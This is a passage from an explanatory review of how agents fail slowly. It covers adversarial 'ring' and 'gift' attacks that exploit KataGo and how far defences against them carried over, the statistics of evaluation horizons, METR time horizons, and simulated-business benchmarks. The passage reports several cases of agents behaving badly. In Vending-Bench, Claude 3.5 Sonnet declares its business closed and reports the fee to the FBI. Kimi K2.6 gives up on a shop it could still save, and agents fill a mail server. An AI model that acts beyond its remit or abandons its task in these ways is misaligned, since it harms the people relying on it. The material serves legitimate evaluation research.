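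At move 74 White begins to use its dead stones. Over about the next hundred moves, it leads Black into building a chain that forms a closed ring, and slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Black is so strong in the area that it seems able to ignore many of White's moves. Until move 189 Black could still save the ring with one straightforward move and win by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo doesn't play it, and after move 189 nothing can save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

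In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before White captures the ring. The attacker's estimates are less confident and change much more gradually. KataGo estimates the final result without discounting, so the error arises because it misjudges the position, not because it gives a distant defeat less weight.

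KataGo did not need to look far ahead at its last chance to save the ring. Wang and colleagues counted the moves from that point to the earliest possible capture and found an average of about six when KataGo searched little and eight when it used ten million visits. More search helped to some extent. In ten decisive positions, KataGo chose the wrong move every time at 1,600 visits but a winning move in eight at 500,000. In five other positions, from games it had lost at a million visits, it did not find a saving move even with a billion. Search relies on the network's evaluation of the positions it reaches, so looking a few moves further ahead may not help if the network still rates the doomed ring as safe.

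The researchers also tested whether the ring itself was the problem. They changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo then gave a very different evaluation. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information about free neighbouring points along connected stones without detecting when that information has come full circle. It would then count the same points several times and rate the group as very safe. Such rings are rare in ordinary games. When one does appear, self-play is a poor way to correct the mistake because the opponent is a copy that also rates the group as safe, so it has little reason to attack.

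Humans can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independent bot based on KataGo and the strongest then available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. The weakness therefore does not depend on a memorised sequence of moves that confuses only one program.

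### Adding the missing experience

If KataGo lost because rings were too rare in its training, adding more of them should help. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. Wu had picked these positions by hand and included similar groups with different numbers of free points. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of its 400 games against KataGo with a moderate amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved versions, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

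Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried harder to remove the weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo, and also alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest attacker.

| Defended version | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
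|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last attacker in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | A separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo pointlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. KataGo's developer had added positions from this attack and the December ring attack to its training by the May 2024 version.

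The extra experience helped. Defenders in the contest usually beat all the earlier attackers once they used at least 16 visits, and the new attacks on KataGo won less often than the original had against the undefended program. But what the defenders learned did not carry over well when attackers varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn the general defence from a short explanation. The defenders had seen many rings and still failed to recognise the next variant, so lack of experience is only part of the problem.

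Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's weakness to ring attacks came from its type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They trained a Go program of professional strength with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and ring attacks beat it as well. They concluded that self-play was a likely remaining cause, since a program may explore little when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning.

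*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that self-play isn't the only cause of this weakness. Its two networks learned only from a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, the purely convolutional network still had an attack probability of 70%, perhaps because rings are also rare in human games. Mixing in transformer layers cut this to 24%, so the type of network seems to matter too, though a test on recorded games can't show how the better network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

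The attack was still a standard example in December 2025, when *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* cited it alongside a faster method of finding situations that agents handle badly. Finding weaknesses already took much less computation than removing them. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender.

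## Evaluation horizon: what a test of a given length can detect

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an attacker to look for it. In most tests of agents, evaluators instead watch ordinary work for a fixed time, and what they find depends partly on how long they watch.

A short test can miss slow harm in two ways. It may end before the harm begins, or the harm may have begun but still be smaller than the chance differences between runs. Repeating the test helps only in the second case, because more runs make it easier to distinguish a small effect from chance.

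### How many runs it takes to see a slow loss

Suppose a new purchasing policy loses 0.5 percentage points of profit a day against a control, the policy it would replace. It is 5 points behind after ten days and 45 points behind after ninety. Results also vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each arm of the comparison (the new policy and the control) then needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

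runs, where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference the testers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

At ten days Δ is 5, and the formula gives about 250 runs per arm. At ninety days it gives 3.1, so about four runs are enough. (A t-test, which has to estimate the standard deviation from those same few runs, would need five.)

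This example favours the long test because it keeps the standard deviation at 20. If each day's luck is independent, the variance of the total grows in proportion to time, and a standard deviation of 20 at day 10 becomes 60 at day 90. The ninety-day test then needs 28 runs per arm, and both tests use about 2,500 days of simulated business per arm. Under those conditions, a long test is no better at overcoming noise than many short ones. Its advantage is that it can catch harm that starts late or speeds up.

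The table gives the runs per arm for both kinds of noise, and for a loss that begins only after 14 days.

| Length of test | Immediate loss, constant spread | Immediate loss, growing spread | Loss after 14 days, constant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 250 | 250 | no number is enough |
| 20 days | 63 | 126 | 700 |
| 30 days | 28 | 84 | 100 |
| 90 days | 4 | 28 | 5 |

With the delay, only six days of the loss have built up by the end of a twenty-day test, so the testers need about 700 runs per arm to detect it.

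In a simulated business, testers can reduce the number of runs they need by giving both policies the same customers and the same random events. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the ten-day test for an immediate loss needs 25 pairs instead of 250 runs per arm. But testers who don't know where harm will appear have to watch many measures, which requires more runs. Checking twenty measures while keeping the overall rate of false alarms at 5% raises the ten-day requirement from 250 to about 480 runs per arm.

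### What a longer task adds

Another way to look for slow harm is to give agents longer tasks and see whether they fail more often. They usually do, but independent errors alone would make failure more likely on a longer task, so the extra failures aren't by themselves evidence of slow harm. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish three explanations, of which only the last resembles a slow-acting failure: a longer task has more stages that can go wrong, its stages may be harder, or the agent's earlier work may make later work harder.

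Their proposal is to predict the result of the long task from short ones. Testers divide the task into stages that they can check separately, such as finding a bug, changing the data model and passing the final tests. They start the same agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint, with the earlier stages already done properly, and record its success rate $q_i$. If all the stages are necessary and the checkpoints fit together, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product of these rates. The horizon residual compares the prediction with what happens when the agent does the whole task by itself:

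$$P_{\text{expected}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n, \qquad \Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

If the agent succeeds at each of five stages 90% of the time, the predicted success rate for the whole task is 59%. If it completes the whole task in only 40% of runs, the residual is $\ln(0.59/0.40) = 0.39$. Success has fallen 50 points from the single-stage rate. Ordinary compounding accounts for 31 of those points, and the residual reflects the other 19. A residual near zero would mean that compounding explains the result, and a negative one would mean that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps by repairing earlier mistakes.

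If testers also check the full runs at the end of each stage, they can see where the gap appears. If the success rate drops from 90% to 83% at every stage, each stage contributes about 0.08 to the residual. If the first four stages still succeed 90% of the time and the last only 61%, the last stage contributes the whole residual. A slow-acting failure could easily produce the second pattern, because damage can build up through four stages that all pass. Peng and colleagues caution that a gap that appears at one stage may have started earlier.

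Estimating the residual also takes a fair amount of data. According to an approximate formula in the paper, with 50 runs of each stage and 50 of the whole task, the residual of 0.39 would have a standard error of about 0.20, so its 95% interval would just include zero. With 100 runs of each, the interval would be about 0.11 to 0.67.

Peng and colleagues found no published study that carried out their whole procedure, but they cite a close one, ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same program, one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed from correct code, so the agents' earlier changes evidently made later bugs harder to fix. But the benchmark's 100 chains contain only 304 bugs,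 about three each, so a fairly short test can detect some of this harm.

A positive residual can have causes other than slow-acting harm. An agent will do badly at stage 5 if it deleted an important file at stage 2, or if it loses track of its instructions in a long record of its own work. Peng and colleagues suggest clearing the record or repairing the files to see which closes the gap. A residual of zero does not rule out slow harm either, because both success rates omit anything the stage checks and final score do not measure. Applying the method to a business would also require a checkpoint of a well-run company at, say, day 60, with customers as satisfied as two months of good service would have made them.

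### How success falls with length

HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, varies task length. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks either by adding necessary steps or by joining several separate tasks into one. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models attempted more than 700 tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, in over 3,100 runs.

In HORIZON, success held steady or declined gradually over the first extensions and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites, while agents performed moderately well for longer on operating systems and databases. With a constant error rate, the steepest fall would come first. If every added part succeeded 80% of the time, for example, success would fall by 20 points, then 16, then 13. A late drop suggests that the later parts were harder or that earlier work interfered with them. However, some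 extensions may also add more actions than others, and HORIZON has no matched short stages, so its results can't separate these explanations.

A language model sorted the failed runs into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on 40 of the runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Typical examples are carrying out sub-tasks in an unworkable order and ignoring an instruction from early in the run. Their main chart of failure types compares the four settings rather than different task lengths, so it is better evidence that these failures are common than that they become more common in longer tasks.

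Most of these failures would be visible by the end of the task. Wang and colleagues cite an incident from another study, *Agents of Chaos*, that is closer to slow-acting harm. Agents kept saving large email attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working, although each save was reasonable on its own. Even this case only partly fits the definition, since somebody could presumably delete the files.

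Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested whether agents do worse on long tasks because of the number of steps or the amount of text in their context. Nine models did artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. In one version, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the full history. Another version shortened the history, and a third put all the instructions into a single turn.

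With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. The factor was 0.50 with the shortened history and 0.67 with a single turn, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full-history result. Because shortening the history made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that the cause is the number of steps rather than the length of the text. But shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier reasoning, and this loss could have outweighed a benefit from the shorter text.

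Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so multiplying the accuracy of early steps would overestimate success over a whole run. In a separate task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, always succeeded with 2 or 4 links and succeeded 87% of the time with 8. If the two halves of a 16-link chain were independent, it would succeed $0.87^2$, or 76%, of the time. It succeeded only 13% of the time, so a test that stopped at eight links would have missed most of the decline. The corresponding residual is about 1.8, although the method of Peng and colleagues requires restarting the model halfway, which Mittal did not do.

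Nearly all the models in Mittal's paper date from 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The paper's projections for well-known benchmarks are also unreliable. They start from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, which would give 2% success over eight steps, but the paper reports 42%. In most of these tasks, a single error ruins the answer, so the steady accumulation of small losses plays little part in the results. The results still show that a short run can be a misleading guide to a long one even when the harm isn't delayed.

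### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure with "horizon" in its name, the 50% time horizon, is about the difficulty of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the agent's success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with an eight-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours.

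METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon of a working week therefore doesn't mean that METR watched the agent for a week or followed what happened to its work afterwards.

METR designed most of these tasks to be self-contained, with results that a program can score. That makes the comparison with people fair, but it leaves out later consequences, such as customers remembering last month's deliveries or colleagues having to extend the code next year. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, so noise is less of a problem than in the ten-day test above, but the runs end before any such consequences begin. Harm that builds up within a task can lower the score, and METR's typical long task is debugging a complex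 system in which each fix reveals new problems. However, the score doesn't distinguish that kind of failure from any other.

METR updated the measure in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

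The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article also says that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as it is with slow-acting losses.

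Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure precisely. Before the update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them.

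The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Better data could correct these problems, but time horizons would still be a measure of difficulty.

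### Long experiments and early indicators

Other fields have dealt with late effects for much longer. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied how people learn to ignore advertisements (*Focusing on the Long-term*, 2015). Showing more advertisements can bring in more clicks immediately, but people who see poor ones learn to stop looking. The researchers showed two groups of users different advertisements for an extended period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from what they had learned earlier. The work contributed to Google's decision to halve the advertising load in its mobile search.

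This design would work well for testing agents. Two purchasing policies could each run a set of businesses for two months, and then a single caretaker policy could take over all of them. If one policy's businesses then did worse, that policy had left them in a worse state, even if its own results had looked just as good. The testers wouldn't need to know in advance whether the damage was to the stock, the contracts or the customers' patience. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o didn't include a second period like this.

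With real customers, the experiment needs many businesses that don't affect one another and a policy that stays unchanged throughout. The second condition is a problem when models are replaced quickly. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a ninety-day experiment on the older model would have ended after its replacement was released. The customers would also suffer any harm the experiment was meant to detect, and that harm might be irreversible. In a simulation, ninety days can pass quickly and nobody is harmed, but the simulated customers lose patience only if the designer has programmed them to.

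Early indicators can shorten the test needed to estimate a long-term effect. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term results into a forecast of a long-term one. They applied this method to a job-training experiment in California and found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the programme affects the long-term result only through the short-term ones, so two people with the same early employment record should have the same prospects whether or not they received the training.

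For a purchasing agent, the indicators might be the share of orders that arrive in full, the number of complaints and how often each customer orders. Testers would first have to run many different policies for a year or so to learn how these early figures relate to later profit. After that, each new policy would need only a short test, but the method can't detect harm that has no early sign.

An indicator that predicts well can mislead when something new acts on it. Doctors knew that patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial's 1991 results, 63 of 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The drugs improved the indicator but harmed patients in some other way. Similarly, if earlier purchasing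 policies all kept prices the same, the share of orders delivered in full might have predicted whether customers stayed, but a new purchasing agent could deliver every order in full and still drive customers away by raising prices.

The danger is greater if developers also train agents on the indicator, because the agents will learn ways to improve it that do nothing for the long-term result. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about agents on long tasks, where developers increasingly score individual steps in both training and testing. If both sets of scores use the same assumptions about what counts as progress, the test will miss the same problems as the training.

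An opponent can exploit an indicator without any such training. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is an early indicator of a game's result. It had been reliable over millions of ordinary games, but it failed against the ring attack.

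## Simulated businesses as tests of delayed losses

Simulated businesses make long tests practical. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a language-model agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched the web for suppliers, ordered goods by email, set prices and told a second agent when to fill the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours and could cover more than 200 simulated days.

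Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed. Typically, the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the delivery date given in an email, and tried to stock them. The attempt failed because the goods arrived later in the day. The agent only needed to wait for the next email, but it strayed from the task instead. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

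Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the models stopped selling because their memory filled up. Each model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which the memory filled up. Sonnet kept selling for about 51 days after its memory was full. Nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a full memory is unlikely to explain the failures on its own.

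These collapses often took a long run to appear, but they weren't slow-acting. A single misunderstanding usually started them, sales stopped at once, and the remedy stayed available throughout.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Language models still play the suppliers. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) object in *E-Commerce Bench* that such suppliers respond differently from run to run and that an agent can manipulate them. They argue that this makes it harder to trace a result to the agent's own decisions.

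### One business in three versions

SMB Bench, the produce wholesaler described earlier, is better suited to testing for slow-acting losses. Bansal and colleagues built six businesses, each with three versions of the same 90-day quarter, for a total of 18 tasks. In the normal version, restaurants and caterers don't react to short deliveries. In the customer-loss version, they order less after short deliveries. The supplier-shock version adds the supplier that becomes unreliable. On day 0, the buyer sees the same records in all three versions.

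The normal version is a matched control. A buyer that can't use the software or misjudges prices will do badly in every version, but neglecting customers causes delayed damage only in the two versions where customers react.

When a product runs out, the buyer's sales log understates demand. If a product sells 9,000 grams on a day when the shelf is empty for half the opening hours, demand was probably about 18,000 grams, but the log shows only 9,000. A buyer that orders to match the log will run out again and record low sales again.

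To prevent short deliveries, the buyer can switch on "cover", the costly protection mentioned earlier, which automatically buys missing goods at the local market. Cover draws on the same funds as the wholesale orders, so a buyer that relies on it for too long can run out of cash. The automatic purchases then fail, and customers get short deliveries.

The model starts each morning with a fresh conversation and its own notebook. The final score is the change in the value of the business. The grader writes off stock that won't sell before it spoils. If shortfalls have led customers to order less, it also deducts an estimate of the sales that will be lost over the next 28 days. The model therefore gains little by neglecting its customers in the last week.

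Bansal and colleagues compared the models with two simple programs. A fixed buying rule orders from the cheapest supplier based on the last 14 days of sales, corrected for empty shelves. It made an average of $6,412 a quarter. A scripted expert, which follows wholesalers' practices and covers every customer from day 0, made $10,795.

Across 859 completed runs of 16 models, only three models beat the fixed rule on average, and none beat the expert. GPT-6 Astra made $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, lost $8,667. The averages don't show the large differences between the normal quarters and the others.

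| Buyer | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | −$2,465 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | −$3,594 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | −$5,459 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10,331 | $2,941 | −$7,390 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | −$7,905 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | −$12,741 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$16,171 |

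In normal quarters, Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the fixed rule, but in the changed quarters it lost money while the rule stayed profitable. Claude Fable 5.2 made more than any other model in normal quarters but only $48 more than the rule in the changed ones. A test without delayed losses would have missed most of this, however many quarters it ran. However, the comparison doesn't measure only slow-acting failure, because half of the changed quarters also include the supplier's decline, which the buyer doesn't cause.

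Part of the explanation is that the models bought too little. In a closer analysis of nine models, each bought 5% to 42% less produce by weight than the fixed rule, and runs with smaller purchases earned less. Buying less reduces spoilage, which the buyer can see in its records, but increases lost sales, which don't appear there.

SMB Bench does not measure how common such losses are in business, because Bansal and colleagues selected them for the damage they do. They considered six mechanisms and kept the two that cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25% of normal revenue in four or more of the six businesses. They rejected a reaction by walk-in shoppers, for instance, because its median cost was only 0.06%. The benchmark also simulates only one trade, and its designers specified how customers lose patience. Its three creators work for Oro AI and used it to evaluate their own training method.

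### Noticing a loss and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues also checked 323 quarters from the same nine models in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. In 12 (4%), it also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings of writing this. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 runs but never acted on it in time, while orders from its unprotected customers fell by more than 80%. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the drop in orders to outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until day 71.

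These figures probably understate how often the models noticed the link, because most commercial developers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, and these leave out a lot. In 91 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra explained in their notebooks why they had held back an order, but the summaries never included the reason. DeepSeek's full reasoning included it in 43 of 45 cases.

In customer-loss quarters, two other models had little to notice, because Gemini 4 Argon had covered everything its customers ordered by day 14 and GPT-6 Astra had covered about 94%. These two models account for just over a fifth of the 323 quarters. They also covered most orders in normal quarters, so this looks like general caution rather than a response to losing customers. Caution wasn't enough to make a buyer successful, since Gemini 4 Argon earned only $1,501 on average.

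Comparing behaviour avoids the problem of incomplete notes. Bansal and colleagues measured how much each model increased its cover between day 14 and day 88, and compared customer-loss quarters with normal ones. A model that had learned from losing customers should have increased its cover more in the customer-loss quarters. None of the 15 models with data showed a clear difference. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an extra rise of 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −4 to 44. With 18 runs of each kind, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, and it excludes anything a model learned in the first two weeks.

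In both the normal and the customer-loss version of one business, Grok 4.7 found no link between shortfalls and later orders in eight days of records, so it decided not to pay for protection until it saw demand fall. Waiting cost nothing in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version the unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their original volume. Grok 4.7's reading of the records was fair, but eight days without visible harm was not a good reason to wait, because the harm takes weeks to appear and costs far more than the protection.

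The models also failed to act on problems they had already seen. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a forecast of demand for a product, it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, kept ordering too little, and ran out on nine of the next ten days. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol responded to a bad week by noting that it should order more stock, but it raised its orders in only 8 of them. When Bansal and colleagues replayed those episodes in the simulator using the orders from the notes, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of quarterly sales.

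In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) studied the same gap using a simulated electronics importer. Each week for 26 weeks, a model reads reports on topics such as port delays and demand, writes down what it thinks is happening, and places an order that takes at least three weeks to arrive by sea. Six hidden conditions, including the state of the port and the health of the supplier, can worsen and recover. Four models each ran the same 50 scenarios.

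All four were good at noticing trouble. They named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problem began. Their costs were another matter. Deb and Krishnan scored them on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning and 1 is a program that calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the same weekly reports. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. The two models with negative scores had named the problems slightly faster than the other two. (The program has one advantage, since it knows the true odds of each event and the models get only a description in words.)

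The models underreacted in some cases and overreacted in others. When the port became congested, Claude Sonnet 5 counted the goods stuck behind it as available stock and stopped ordering by sea, so its shelves were empty for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but then locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra goods and ordered another 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week. The costs continued long after the canal had reopened. Models that got better at acting on a diagnosis would also need to keep their response in proportion to the problem.

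The models in STOCKTAKE noticed far more than those in SMB Bench, and the design of the tests probably explains much of the difference. STOCKTAKE's instructions describe the six conditions, and the weekly report has a separate indicator for each. These conditions are also outside events that the model's orders never affect. In SMB Bench, the buyer has to think of the possibility that its own deliveries two weeks ago caused today's small order.

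This matters for the third premise of the argument, that nothing else supplies the caution missing from training. The models clearly have enough business knowledge to recognise a shortage when a report shows one, but both studies suggest that this knowledge doesn't reliably lead them to place the right order at the right time.

### Training a buyer from the middle of a quarter

Bansal and colleagues also used their simulator to train buyers. In an early attempt, they rewarded each decision about restocking onions for the profit it seemed to bring. The daily scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. Products share trucks, storage space and cash, so an order that looks good for onions can leave too little for other products. The daily score was an estimate of long-term prospects (see the section on discounting) that ranked decisions wrongly.

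Copying good buyers didn't work either. An open model trained on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs took over 24 saved businesses on day 60. It broke down in 17 cases with errors such as malformed commands, and it never beat the original buyer. The imitation may have failed because the public records contain the buyers' actions but not the private reasoning behind them.

They got further by practising from saved positions. They restored a business from a stronger model's run, as it stood on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, finish the quarter four times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. All four attempts shared the same history and random events, which makes the causes of later losses easier to identify, much as in the branching methods for credit assignment.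 The training used only 64 attempts from 16 positions. In half of the positions, all four attempts got the same reward, which left nothing to learn from.

The researchers then tested the model on a business they had kept out of development. The trained and untrained versions received the same instructions, and each ran four quarters of every kind.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, normal quarters | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
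| Average profit, customer-loss quarters | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| Average profit, supplier-shock quarters | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |
| Average profit, all 12 quarters | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Withdrawals of cover per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognition of the effects of empty shelves | 85% | 86% |

The trained model did better in every kind of quarter, but the overall gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The drop from three severe losses to one could also be due to chance, since each version ran only 12 quarters. The change in the use of cover is more convincing, because the trained model never withdrew it in any normal or customer-loss quarter. In its worst quarter, the untrained model treated one normal order after a short delivery as evidence that cover wasn't worth the price. It switched cover off 31 times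 in two days, which led to 441 kilograms of missing goods.

Training evidently made the model more consistent but didn't help it detect more. The model also didn't have to discover that short deliveries drive customers away, because the test instructions already included advice to cover every customer from the first morning and seldom switch this off. The researchers had drawn that advice from the records of earlier runs.

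In another simulated business, used during development, better instructions alone raised the average result from a loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, and training raised it further to $2,419. Those averages include heavy penalties for runs that broke down, and the instructions also helped the model avoid breakdowns. Even so, telling the model about the delayed effect seems to have helped more than this small amount of training.

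Protecting customers then exposed a different slow loss. The trained model kept an average of only 0.89 days' worth of stock, although deliveries took 1.32 days, and relied on automatic emergency purchases to fill the gaps. These cost it $11,868 a quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra on the same business. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending went on goods when affordable wholesale offers were still open. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the cash ran out and some of the automatic purchases failed.

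An instruction to keep stock low enough to sell before any price reduction may be to blame. The training may also have contributed, because all the practice began on day 60 or later, after another buyer had chosen the suppliers and built up the stock. The model therefore never practised the decisions of the first two months.

### What a final balance can't show

The other simulations mostly run for longer than SMB Bench, but length alone doesn't make a slow-acting failure visible. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. Research takes weeks to bring benefits, and poor service later leads to cancellations and a worse reputation. Of 16 models with three runs each, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude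 Fable 5's best run reached $12.6 million, while a program with fixed prices and a few simple rules reached $15.8 million. The program had an advantage because the researchers had tried many versions of its rules and reported the best.

The score is the cash left on the last day, so it misses damage that would show up only later. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol's company had lost its last customer by day 420, yet its $11.3 million put it in second place. Running down a company for cash may be the right choice if nothing after day 500 counts. But as a test of whether an agent looks after a business, the score has the same flaw as an episode that ends before the consequences arrive. SMB Bench's deduction for lost customers partly fixes this.

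Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, and again no model they tested finished above its starting cash. This suggests that the length of the task isn't the only cause of the models' difficulties. But a company without customers may need more than 50 days to recover its initial spending, which could make the short version hard for a different reason.

In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a model runs an online shop for 365 days, using product data from a Chinese wholesale site. Refunds and bad reviews come long after the decision to sell a product, and they lower the rating of the whole shop. Eight models, each with two kinds of supporting software, completed 48 runs. The best combination of model and software ended with 27% of the average net assets of three people who had never run an online shop, but ten of the 16 combinations beat a simple rule-based program.

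One run by Claude Opus 4.8 comes close to a slow-acting failure. The model concluded that removing weak products would send more shoppers to the remaining ones, which was false in this simulation, and saved the idea in its memory. It cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Each removal was minor, and the model could have relisted the products at any time, but by day 322 it had lost months of sales.

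In other runs, the business declined as the model neglected it. On day 104, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its shop could not be saved, and it then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods, although it still had useful options. Shi and colleagues describe such cases only as possible reasons for the poor results, because they did not rerun the shop with the mistake corrected.

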